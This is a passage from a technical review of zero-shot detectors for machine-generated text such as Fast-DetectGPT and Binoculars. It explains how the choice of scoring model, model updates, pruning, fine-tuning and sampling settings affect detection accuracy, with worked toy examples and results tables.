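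Replacing the baseline does not help here, because all writers share the same baseline in any single context, so it cannot change their ranking. With a separate sampling model R, the mean numerator is the cross-entropy of R and Q minus the cross-entropy of S and Q. The R from the Binoculars example raises every numerator in the table by 0.16 and leaves the differences between writers unchanged. Dividing as Binoculars does gives ratios of 0.52, 0.83, 1.17 and 1.49 from top to bottom, which is the same order. A baseline helps only when texts differ in how predictable their contexts are.

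### Reversed ordering

When machine text has the higher cross-entropy under Q, the detector's ranking is reversed and its AUROC falls below 0.5. Unlike ordinary weakness, where scores overlap and the AUROC approaches 0.5, this reversal gets worse as texts get longer. For the source that prefers "pot", the AUROC against the human writers is about 0.4 for a single position and would be about 0.001 for texts with 100 such positions, all independent.

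Flipping the sign of the score would fix this case, but the detector would then miss the sharper source and the source identical to Q, which both score above the human writers. Someone who has a single text and does not know its source cannot tell which sign to use.

### Why machine texts scored 3 and not 0

A score of zero for a source identical to Q does not explain why the machine texts of Bao and colleagues scored around 3. More recent theory supports the value of zero. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) describes AdaDetectGPT, a detector that first transforms the log-probabilities with a function learned from data and then centres them as Fast-DetectGPT does. For text from the target model, the centred terms form a martingale difference sequence, meaning that each term averages zero whatever came before it.

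*AdaDetectGPT* (2025) combines this property with a version of the central limit theorem to derive a threshold from a formula. For a long text from the target model, the normalised sum is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold that misses only 5% of such texts would be about −1.64, but it would also flag most human texts, because they score near 0.

The way the texts were generated probably explains this. Mitchell and colleagues, whose procedure Bao and colleagues followed, say they sampled their texts from the "raw conditional distribution" at temperature 1. But the code that Mitchell and colleagues released calls a standard generation function from Hugging Face, a company whose software is widely used to run language models, and sets no top-k value in the main experiments. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* and an earlier version of the page, *text generation*,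 both list a default of 50. Unless something overrode that default, the models could choose only among their 50 most likely tokens at each step.

Fast-DetectGPT's script appears to do the same. A later copy modified by another user, Bao's *subnet32-llm-detector / scripts /data_builder.py*, also passes no top-k value by default. It has a separate option for exact conditional probabilities, which switches off top-k and top-p and sets the temperature to 1. This suggests that the default does not give exact samples, since the option would otherwise be unnecessary.

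The published results are also consistent with a hidden top-k cutoff of 50 in the default settings. Averaged over five source models and three datasets, the AUROC of plain log-likelihood rose in small, regular steps, from 0.868 with the default settings to 0.895 with k = 40 and 0.923 with k = 30. Holtzman and colleagues found that moving from the full distribution to k = 40 took the perplexity of GPT-2's text from well above the human level to well below it. If the default settings had sampled from the full distribution, the move to k = 40 should therefore have changed the AUROC much more.

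Holtzman and colleagues found that text sampled with p = 0.95 was much less predictable than text sampled with k = 40, yet Bao and colleagues found text sampled with p = 0.96 easier to detect than text sampled with k = 40, with a log-likelihood AUROC of 0.932. This makes sense if the default top-k cut at 50 still applied and top-p removed more tokens from the remaining 50. The hidden default also explains much of the disagreement between Holtzman and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues over whether a model's raw samples are more predictable than human text.

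A small cut can produce a score of 3 because the excess accumulates over the text. If the toy model samples only from its top two words, the probability of "cup" rises to 0.78 and that of "pot" to 0.22, and the mean numerator rises from zero to 0.17. The standard deviation per token is 0.70, so a text of L tokens scores about 0.24 × √L. The released code generates texts of 150 to 200 tokens, which would score between 2.9 and 3.4. The close match is a coincidence, since the toy cut removes a tenth of the probability and the real proportion varies from position to position. For the real texts to score 3, the excess had to average roughly a quarter of a standard deviation per token. A missing prompt cannot explain this excess, because the 30-token opening that served as the prompt remained in the text given to the scorer.

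Real human texts score near 0, rather than below it as in the toy example, because training adjusts Q to predict human text as well as possible. If human words were on average more surprising than Q's entropy implied, a slightly higher temperature would improve the fit, and if they were less surprising, a slightly lower one would. At the best fit, the average surprise equals the average entropy, so the mean numerator for human text is zero, at least for text like the training data.

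Exact samples from Q would have the same mean, so Fast-DetectGPT would have little difference to detect. Truncation therefore probably accounts for much of the near-perfect white-box accuracy on these base models.

### Early experiments with mismatched scorers

Mitchell and colleagues tested how well DetectGPT works when one model generates a text and another scores it. They used GPT-2, GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Each model scored texts generated by all three, which gave nine combinations. For each combination, they used 200 samples from each of three datasets (news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories) and 50 rewritten variants per text. DetectGPT did best when a model scored its own text. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better scorers on average than GPT-J, even though GPT-J is larger.

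Bao and colleagues then fixed GPT-Neo as the scorer and tested it on text from five models. For Fast-DetectGPT, they also fixed GPT-J as the sampling model. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the same three kinds of text.

| Source model | DetectGPT, source scores | DetectGPT, GPT-Neo scores | Fast-DetectGPT, source scores | Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-Neo scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.992 | 0.852 | 0.997 | 0.983 |
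| OPT 2.7B | 0.976 | 0.839 | 0.991 | 0.957 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| GPT-J | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.987 | 0.959 |
| GPT-NeoX | 0.894 | 0.840 | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Average | 0.955 | 0.874 | 0.989 | 0.968 |

With GPT-Neo as scorer, DetectGPT reached 0.98 on GPT-Neo's own text but 0.84 to 0.86 on text from the other four models. The worst drop was on Wikipedia-style paragraphs by GPT-2, from 0.99 to 0.74. Fast-DetectGPT lost far less in absolute terms, but it also started with less error. When the source was unknown, the distance from a perfect score nearly tripled for both methods, from 0.045 to 0.126 for DetectGPT and from 0.011 to 0.032 for Fast-DetectGPT.

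The loss was larger for some sources outside this group. On text from the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama, Fast-DetectGPT's average fell from 0.94 to 0.81 when GPT-Neo replaced Llama as the scorer. On Llama 2 text, it fell from 0.94 to 0.79, and on Llama 2's news text alone, from 0.93 to 0.70. The average fell much less on text from OPT, also with 13 billion parameters, from 0.99 to 0.94.

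Bao and colleagues suspect that training data are responsible. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were all trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, and OPT was trained on a larger set that included it, whereas Llama was trained on a different mixture. Models with similar training data should make similar predictions, which would keep KL(S‖Q) small. The comparison is only suggestive, because Llama's text was harder to detect even when Llama scored it.

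Text can be easy to detect despite a large mismatch between the scorer and the source, if the source's entropy is low enough. Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo as scorer averaged 0.87 on text from GPT-3, a base model, and 0.96 on text from ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's post-training and its unseen instructions should have moved it further from GPT-Neo. Bao and colleagues suggest that post-training pushed ChatGPT towards high-probability tokens. Yang and colleagues found that post-training can make the branching factor two to five times smaller, which lowers entropy by 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token. The KL divergence would have to grow by more than that to outweigh the benefit. Bao and colleagues also sampled ChatGPT at a temperature of 0.8, which lowers entropy too, so the higher score cannot be attributed to post-training alone.

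In the toy example, all four writers chose words in the same context, but a real source also writes the context for its later words. GPT-Neo's predictions were usually more certain on ChatGPT's texts than on human ones, so a detector that treated high entropy as the sign of machine text had an AUROC of only 0.27. These predictable contexts raise the log-likelihood of ChatGPT's texts, which helps a log-likelihood detector, but curvature subtracts this effect. This may partly explain why plain log-likelihood, with an AUROC of 0.94, came close to Fast-DetectGPT on ChatGPT and clearly beat DetectGPT, at 0.82.

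### Why small models were often the best scorers

*Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2024) extended the grid to 16 sources and 23 scorers of 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Each source continued the first 20 tokens of human-written Wikipedia paragraphs or stories, and the paper measured how well each scorer separated the results from the originals, mainly with DetectGPT's perturbation method. The best scorers were among the smallest. OPT with 125 million parameters averaged 0.92 over all sources, while the 6.7-billion version averaged 0.54 and GPT-J averaged 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

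Many of the large scorers' results were well below 0.5, which is the reversed ordering of the toy example in real data.

| Source model | AUROC, OPT 125M scores | AUROC, OPT 6.7B scores |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 (a compressed GPT-2) | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| OPT 125M | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.67 |
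| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Mireshghallah and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that a large model gives high scores to little text other than its own, while a small model has a smoother probability surface and also gives high scores to text from other models. They also observe that the large model fits human text better.

The derivation supports the last observation more than the idea of over-claiming. Detection depends on the gap between the cross-entropies of human and machine text under Q, not on how high either score is. The small OPT model gave lower log-probabilities than the large one to text in general, including machine text, but it was especially bad at predicting human text, which kept the gap wide. As a scorer improves, the cross-entropy of human text falls because training minimises it, but the mistakes of a weak source do not become equally predictable.

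In the extreme case of a scorer that predicted human writing perfectly, Q would equal P and the gap would be:

H(P) − H(S) − KL(S‖P)

Such a scorer would rank a source model's text as more human than real human text whenever the source's differences from human usage outweighed its lower entropy. DistilGPT2 text scored by a far stronger model is probably close to this case. The reversal does not come from the perturbation method alone, because it also occurs with plain log-likelihood, where OPT 6.7B had an AUROC of 0.40 on text from OPT 125M.

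Comparing checkpoints from a single model's training is a cleaner test because the scorer's size stays constant. Mireshghallah and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of models with published training checkpoints. On ChatGPT's text, the AUROC of the 2.8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.75 after 1,000 training steps to 0.52 after 143,000. The 70-million-parameter model had 0.75 at both points and slightly more in between. This fits the derivation if the large model kept improving on human text long after the small one had stopped. Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute the decline to a tighter fit to the training data, which is compatible with this explanation. Memorisation may also contribute, since Pythia's training data, the Pile, includes Wikipedia, and a large model may have learned some of the human test paragraphs.

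Model family also mattered, though less than size. On text from OPT 6.7B, the smaller OPT models reached 0.90 to 0.91, while GPT-Neo and GPT-2 models about the size of the smallest OPT reached 0.87 and 0.85. Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that shared training data are not critical. However, all their source models with known training data were trained on the Pile or a similar collection of web pages, so the grid could not show losses like those on Llama.

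The preference for small scorers also depends on which sources the average includes. Thirteen of the 16 sources had 6.7 billion parameters or fewer, and the large scorers failed worst on the smallest of them. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, a small scorer did better with the perturbation method but not with log-likelihood, where OPT 125M and OPT 6.7B both scored 0.94 on each source. So the cross-entropy argument explains the reversals on weak sources, but not why DetectGPT did so much worse with a large scorer on strong ones.

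Fast-DetectGPT's results on GPT-3 are mixed in the same way. On biomedical answers, its AUROC fell from 0.76 with GPT-2 as scorer to 0.72 with GPT-Neo and 0.67 with GPT-J. On news, GPT-2 was the worst scorer, at 0.91, compared with 0.94 for GPT-Neo and 0.93 for GPT-J. A small scorer is a reasonable choice when the source might be a weak model, but no scorer in these experiments was best for every source and kind of text.

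## What happens when the source model is updated, fine-tuned or pruned

A zero-shot detector usually keeps the same scoring model from year to year, but source models change every few months. Companies release new versions, sometimes under the same name. Outside developers fine-tune open models for particular uses, and others prune them, removing parts of the network so that it is smaller and needs less compute. Any of these changes can alter both the source's entropy and its KL divergence from the scorer, so the average score may rise or fall.

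### Successive versions of the same model

*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects on 29 versions of models from seven families. Each version wrote 150 news articles, stories, biomedical answers, social media posts and peer reviews. For news, stories and reviews, the prompt asked for about 150 words beginning with a given human opening. The biomedical prompt asked for about 50 words, and the social media prompt asked the model to rephrase a human post. Nine of the 14 detectors were zero-shot. Fast-DetectGPT ran in its usual black-box configuration, with GPT-J and GPT-Neo. The prompts, human texts and scorer stayed the same, so a change in AUROC between versions comes from the source model's text.

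| Source model | News | Stories | Biomedical answers | Social media | Peer reviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
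| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

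The largest drop in accuracy between two releases came with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which followed Claude 3 Haiku by seven months. Fast-DetectGPT did worse than guessing on the peer reviews and social media posts that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote. The detector's accuracy also differed by 0.10 between the two releases named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so knowing the model's name is not enough to tell which accuracy to expect.

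Random variation in the generated texts cannot explain drops this large. When Yu and colleagues generated a second set of texts with three of the OpenAI models, Fast-DetectGPT's average changed by at most 0.012. But differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between versions are too small to interpret, especially for a single kind of text.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's writing was still distinguishable from human writing. RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphrasing model, improved from 0.67 to 0.82 on the same peer reviews on which Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.94 to 0.46. RADAR's average over all five kinds of text barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.82. GPT-Neo's probabilities no longer reflected the differences between Claude's reviews and human ones.

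A steady average can also hide changes that cancel out. Across four versions of GPT-4, from June 2023 to April 2024, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC stayed between 0.77 and 0.79, but its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.83 on news and rose from 0.49 to 0.58 on social media posts.

Yu and colleagues conclude that more advanced models within a family are harder to detect, but the open models give this limited support. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter chat model became slightly easier to detect over two generations, mostly because of its biomedical answers. The Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters came out after Llama 3.1 and were easier to detect, at 0.94 and 0.93. They are also much smaller, so their results fit a rule based on ability better than one based on release date. GPT-4o-mini fits neither rule. Yu and colleagues cite its social media posts as easier to detect than GPT-4o's, but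 averaged over all five kinds of text, the two models differ by only 0.003.

The paper summarises each model family in one number by averaging the changes in AUROC from a base version, dividing by one plus their standard deviation and multiplying by 100. The standard deviations are small, so the result is close to the average change in hundredths of AUROC. For the Claude Haiku group, all nine zero-shot detectors had negative values. Fast-DetectGPT's was −13.2, about half the drop in the table, because the group also includes Claude 3 Opus, on which the detector lost little. For GPT-4, DetectGPT had +10.0 while log-likelihood had almost zero, so even the direction of a change can depend on the detection score. A positive value does not mean that the AUROC is high; DetectGPT's was 0.52 on the last of these GPT-4 versions.

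Binoculars performs somewhat better across updates. *WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reran both detectors on the news, stories and biomedical answers and added versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Binoculars had the higher mean AUROC in all four families tested, for example 0.84 against 0.76 on GPT-4o. Its AUROC also changed less between versions, by at most 0.03 against 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.06 against 0.10 for Claude Sonnet. The comparison left out Claude Haiku, the hardest case, because it included only families with at least three versions.

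### What post-training does to the choice of words

A new version of a model may differ from the previous one in size, pretraining data, post-training or all three, and companies often disclose none of these. Post-training is a likely cause of changes in style because it directly rewards some ways of answering over others, which shifts probability towards the words that lead to preferred responses. This usually lowers the model's entropy, which helps detection, but it can also make the model more likely to use words to which the scorer assigns low probability.

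In the tea example, suppose post-training changes a model's probabilities for "cup", "pot" and "mug" from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Its entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.39 nats, about as low as that of the toy source that was easiest to detect. But the scoring model Q still gives "pot" a probability of only 0.2, so the average log-probability of the new model's choices under Q is −1.58, well below the human writers' −1.12. The new model's text therefore looks less machine-like, even though the model has become more certain.

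Three EvoBench models share the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base, so differences in their detection scores reflect fine-tuning, not size or pretraining. Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.95 on Meta's own chat version, 0.92 on Vicuna, a chat model by outside developers, and 0.87 on WizardMath, which its developers tuned for mathematics. On biomedical answers, its scores were 0.91, 0.80 and 0.74, respectively. Without results for the untuned base, it is unclear whether fine-tuning itself made detection easier or harder.

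*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) followed models through supervised fine-tuning on example responses and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. On instruction-following tasks in ordinary prose, Fast-DetectGPT and the commercial classifier GPTZero tended to detect the text better after these stages. The paper suggests that models see a lot of machine-written text during post-training and their output comes to resemble it. Lower entropy would also make the text easier to detect, and would fit the earlier result that Fast-DetectGPT did better on ChatGPT than on the base model GPT-3.

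These gains can be consistent with the losses on later versions of Claude and GPT-4o. The first round of post-training may remove most of the removable entropy, and further rounds may mainly change which words the model prefers. Nobody has tested this on the closed models, and outsiders could not easily do so, because separating the two effects would require the source model's full probabilities.

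One pair of answers printed by Yu and colleagues suggests what kind of change occurred between versions. Asked whether the number of needles matters in acupuncture for neck pain, Claude 3 Haiku replied in full, padded sentences. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote: "Effectiveness depends more on precise needle placement, practitioner skill, and individual patient response." Compressed prose has fewer easily predicted connecting words, so its average surprise should be higher. A single example proves little, but counting such words across the 150 answers from each version would be a simple way to check this explanation.

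### Pruned models and the reversed ranking

Pruned models give the clearest evidence that a detector can fail even when the writing has not improved. EvoBench includes three models pruned from Llama 2 7B with Sheared-LLaMA, which removes whole components of the network. In the main test, with GPT-J and GPT-Neo, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.78 on text from a 1.3-billion-parameter version that its developers had trained further after pruning. It averaged 0.61 on text from the same network before that training, although that text was surely worse.

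Yu and colleagues then changed the model that scored text from the pruned and the fine-tuned sources. They used the unpruned Llama 2 7B first and then pruned models, of which Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B worked best. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over the sources and kinds of text.

| Score | Fine-tuned sources, Llama 2 7B scores | Fine-tuned sources, Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B scores | Pruned sources, Llama 2 7B scores | Pruned sources, Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B scores |
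|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Log-rank | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Entropy | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

When the unpruned parent model scored the text, log-likelihood ranked the pruned models' text as more human than the human text. Pruning damages a model's predictions, so the model often picks words to which its parent assigns low probability. The parent predicts human writing well, so the pruned models' text has higher cross-entropy under the parent than human text does. The same reversal occurred when large OPT models scored text from small ones.

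A pruned scorer undoes the reversal in two ways. It shares many of the source models' defects, so it assigns higher probability to their odd choices. It is also worse than its parent at predicting human text, so it assigns that text lower probability. Yu and colleagues describe the benefit as extracting features that related models share, which explains only the first effect.

The entropy row helps explain why Fast-DetectGPT held up better than log-likelihood, at 0.68 against 0.39. If high entropy counts as a sign of machine text, as in the earlier tests by Bao and colleagues, 0.73 means that Llama 2 was usually less certain of the next word in a pruned model's text than in a human one. An odd word makes the words after it harder to predict, and Fast-DetectGPT corrects for much of that difficulty, while log-likelihood does not. The pruned models' poor word choices still lower the score Fast-DetectGPT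 gives the text.

Part of the improvement comes from a white-box match, because Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B is also one of the three sources. The match cannot explain all of it, because even if log-likelihood had detected that model's own text perfectly, the other two sources would still have averaged 0.69. Other pruned scorers helped less, with log-likelihood reaching 0.54 with the 2.7-billion-parameter Sheared-LLaMA and 0.46 with a model pruned by a different method, Wanda. The best scorer was the smallest, so its size may have mattered as well as its ancestry. The experiment had no 1.3-billion-parameter scorer from an unrelated family to separate the effects of size and ancestry.

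### Whether newer models are harder to detect

In *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, David (2026) tested Binoculars on texts from four OpenAI and four Anthropic models released between March 2023 and May 2025. The models wrote each text at temperature 1 from the title of a scientific article, the summary of a news report or a story prompt. The table gives the share of OpenAI texts that Binoculars caught at a 1% false positive rate, followed by the AUROC.

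| Source model | Academic | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62%, 0.99 | 41%, 0.99 | 99%, 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0%, 0.88 | 1%, 0.97 | 40%, 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0%, 0.93 | 9%, 0.85 | 27%, 0.91 |
| o4-mini | 0%, 0.80 | 11%, 0.95 | 30%, 0.97 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the easiest model to detect in every column, but the three later GPT models did not get steadily harder. On news, GPT-4.1 had the lowest AUROC, yet Binoculars caught more of its articles than of GPT-4o's. The Anthropic results were also irregular. For Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, in that order, the catch rate was 49%, 11%, 5% and 6% on academic text, and 94%, 80%, 62% and 81% on stories.

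The catch rates are less precise than they look. For GPT-4.1, David had only about 330 human texts per domain, split between setting the threshold and testing, and one per cent of so few texts is at most three. This imprecision can't explain a drop from 62% to 0%, but it makes the order of 9% and 11% meaningless.

David attributes the decline to newer models writing more like people, but also suggests that GPT-3.5 resembled the Falcon models that Binoculars uses for scoring. Under the second explanation, detection could decline because newer models differ more from Falcon, even if they write no more like people. Results from the same thesis favour this explanation, or at least limit the first, because a classifier that David trained on each model's output caught at least 95% of the texts from each of the eight models. The thesis also describes adapting Binoculars to newer scoring models,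 such as Llama and Qwen, but does not report their results separately, so it is unclear how much of the decline a newer scorer would reverse.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports a larger and later test, covering models up to August 2026. In it, 23 model versions rewrote 4,000 abstracts published in the journal *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018. Each model first reduced an abstract to a list of points and then expanded the list into a new abstract. Fast-DetectGPT used GPT-Neo for both of its roles, and Binoculars used its default Falcon pair. Each detector's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of 5,000 other human-written abstracts from the same journal.

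The median catch rate across the 23 versions was 4.3% for Fast-DetectGPT and 2.5% for Binoculars. Some of the results are below.

| Source model | Date | Caught by Fast-DetectGPT | Caught by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 4.4% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 8.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 3.7% | 0.5% |
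| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 12.4% | 14.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 20.2% | 30.3% |
| Muse-Glimmer (Meta) | August 2026 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 19.8% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | February 2026 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 7.6% | 3.4% |

These failures occurred mainly because the detectors' scores separated the two groups poorly. The median AUROC was only 0.65 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.67 for Binoculars, so no other threshold would have worked well. The threshold came from human abstracts of the same kind as those in the test, so a change of domain had not made it too strict. On GPT-4o's news articles in David's test, by contrast, Binoculars ranked 97% of pairs correctly but caught only 1% of the articles, because a few human texts had very machine-like scores.

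For nine of the 23 versions, Binoculars flagged less than 1% of the rewrites. Its threshold was set to flag 1% of human abstracts, so it was more likely to flag a human abstract than a rewrite from one of these versions.

It is harder to say how much of the failure the new models caused, because the test differs in three ways from the settings where these detectors did well. The source models are newer, the domain is scientific abstracts, and the models rewrote human text instead of composing their own. Rewriting matters because the original fixes much of the content. Depending on the version, the rewrites kept between 70% and 87% of the original's capitalised names and terms on average, and scoring models tend to assign such words low probability whoever writes the sentence around them. Nakajima and Mizuno did not have the same models write abstracts freely, or rewrite news, so their figures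 cannot separate the effects of the three changes.

Together, the two studies give a partial answer. In David's study, Binoculars caught none of the academic texts that GPT-4o wrote from titles, so the detector can fail on academic prose that isn't a rewrite. In the *PNAS* test, it caught only 0.1% of the rewrites by GPT-4, the oldest of the 23 models, so it can also fail when the source model is not recent.

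Still, the newer of the 23 versions tended to produce text that was harder to detect. Binoculars caught a median of 9.4% of the rewrites from the 11 versions released before GPT-5, but a median of about 0.7%, and never more than 3.4%, from the 12 released from GPT-5 onwards. Fast-DetectGPT's medians were 8.5% and 2.6%. The fall was more abrupt than gradual, because some newer versions within the later group were easier to detect again. Binoculars' catch rate rose from 0.6% on Qwen3.5 to 2.5% on Qwen3.6 and 3.4% on Qwen3.8.

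Which version is harder to detect also depends on the task. In EvoBench, the November 2024 release of GPT-4o was harder for Fast-DetectGPT to detect than the May release. On the rewritten abstracts, the same detector caught about twice as many from November as from May. The two tests use different measures, but if the November release wrote more like a human in general, it should have been harder to detect in both. A release date is therefore weak evidence of how detectable a particular model is, even though an old scorer will probably do worse on recent models as a group.

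Hidden reasoning may contribute to the step at GPT-5. Before answering, the GPT-5 models write reasoning that the user does not see, and each word of the answer depends on it. A detector therefore lacks this reasoning as well as the prompt. None of these studies tested the idea, for instance by comparing one model's answers with its reasoning switched on and off.

### Detectors trained on earlier versions

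Nakajima and Mizuno also trained classifiers on the rewrites, which helps show whether the abstracts had become undetectable or whether only the zero-shot detectors missed them. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, on 3,164 human abstracts and as many rewrites. They again set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

Classifiers trained on the version they had to detect caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites, and 97.4% for Muse-Glimmer, the hardest version to detect. Classifiers trained only on a company's earlier versions caught at least 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Trained detectors also go out of date, then, but suddenly, at particular releases. A classifier trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites from GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model, whereas one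 trained only on Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of those from Qwen3.8.

Using newer training data does not solve this by itself. Classifiers trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. David found milder losses in both directions. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 caught 22% of o4-mini's texts, and one trained on o4-mini caught 56% of GPT-3.5's.

Differences in vocabulary explain much of the pattern. For each pair of versions, Nakajima and Mizuno compared word frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no words in common. The more the word frequencies of two versions differed, the worse a classifier trained on one detected text from the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85 over 253 pairs. After adjusting for the time between releases, the company and the length of the rewrites, the correlation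 was −0.80. A much simpler detector, which looks only at which words occur in each sentence, failed at the same two releases.

This correlation applies to trained detectors, not zero-shot ones. A trained detector is fitted to text from one source, so how well it works on another depends on how much the two differ. The result of a zero-shot detector, which isn't trained on any source, depends on how the source and human writers each compare with the scorer. For example, a classifier trained on GPT-4's rewrites detects almost none of GPT-5's, so the two sets must differ a great deal, yet Fast-DetectGPT detected 0.1% of each.

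Training on every version involves a trade-off between flagging human abstracts and missing rewrites. When Nakajima and Mizuno flagged an abstract if any of their 23 classifiers did, they caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on a mixture of all versions flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Setting one joint threshold for the 23 classifiers gave a better balance, with 1.1% of human abstracts flagged and 16.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites missed.

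They also tested Pangram, a commercial detector that the NeurIPS conference used in 2026 to screen one track of submissions. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. Its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for rewrites by GPT-5 to 79.8% for those by Muse-Glimmer, and, by field, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. The miss rate was not significantly related to a model's release date. Pangram caught GPT-5's rewrites most often, although they got past both zero-shot detectors and usually got past classifiers trained on older OpenAI models. These rates are for a version of Pangram that the company retired on 30 September 2026.

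## Sampling settings, prompts and rewriting

The exact model version is not enough to predict how a text will score, because the person running the model also chooses the sampling settings and the prompt. The prompt may be a one-line request or a finished human draft. Each combination of settings and prompt produces a different source distribution S, with its own entropy and its own KL divergence from the scoring model.

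### How decoding settings change the words

A decoding strategy is the rule for picking each token from the model's probabilities. The table shows several strategies applied to the tea example, in a text where "cup" has already occurred. The last column gives the average surprise, in nats, of the word picked when the same model scores it without any adjustment. The toy human writers averaged 1.12 nats.

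| Setting | cup | pot | mug | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified sampling | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Greedy decoding (always the likeliest token) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| Top-k with k = 2, or top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Repetition penalty of 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 1.48 |

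Greedy decoding, low temperatures and truncation all shift probability towards likely tokens such as "cup", which makes the text easier to detect. Mitchell and colleagues point out that top-k and top-p sampling must raise the average log-likelihood of a model's text under that model, because they remove only unlikely tokens. This helps simple scores most. With top-p sampling at p = 0.96, log-rank did as well as DetectGPT on stories.

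Temperature can also change whether a high or low score indicates machine text. Su and colleagues treated high entropy as the sign of machine text and did worse than guessing, though the gap narrowed as the temperature rose. They conclude that low entropy is the better sign for text generated at low temperatures.

The repetition penalty works differently from the other settings. A language model first gives every token a raw score, then takes the exponentials of the scores and rescales them to sum to one. The penalty divides the score of each token that has already appeared by a factor θ. In the table, the raw scores are 11.95 for "cup", 10.69 for "pot" and 10 for "mug", so dividing the first by 1.2 gives 9.95 and puts "cup" last. (Division would raise a negative score, so software such as Hugging Face's multiplies those by θ instead.)

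The penalty's effect depends on the raw scores as well as the probabilities. If all three scores were ten points higher, the ordinary probabilities would be the same, but the penalty would lower the probability of "cup" to 0.06. So even a penalty that looks mild can matter. Dividing a raw score of 20 by 1.05, for example, multiplies the token's odds of selection by 0.39.

Operators use a repetition penalty to stop a model from repeating itself, but it lowers the probability of every token already used, including names, words for the subject, "the" and the comma. These are often the most likely tokens at later positions too. As a text uses more of them, the model more often has to pick a less likely token, while the scoring model still gives the ordinary word a high probability.

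### Detection rates by decoding strategy

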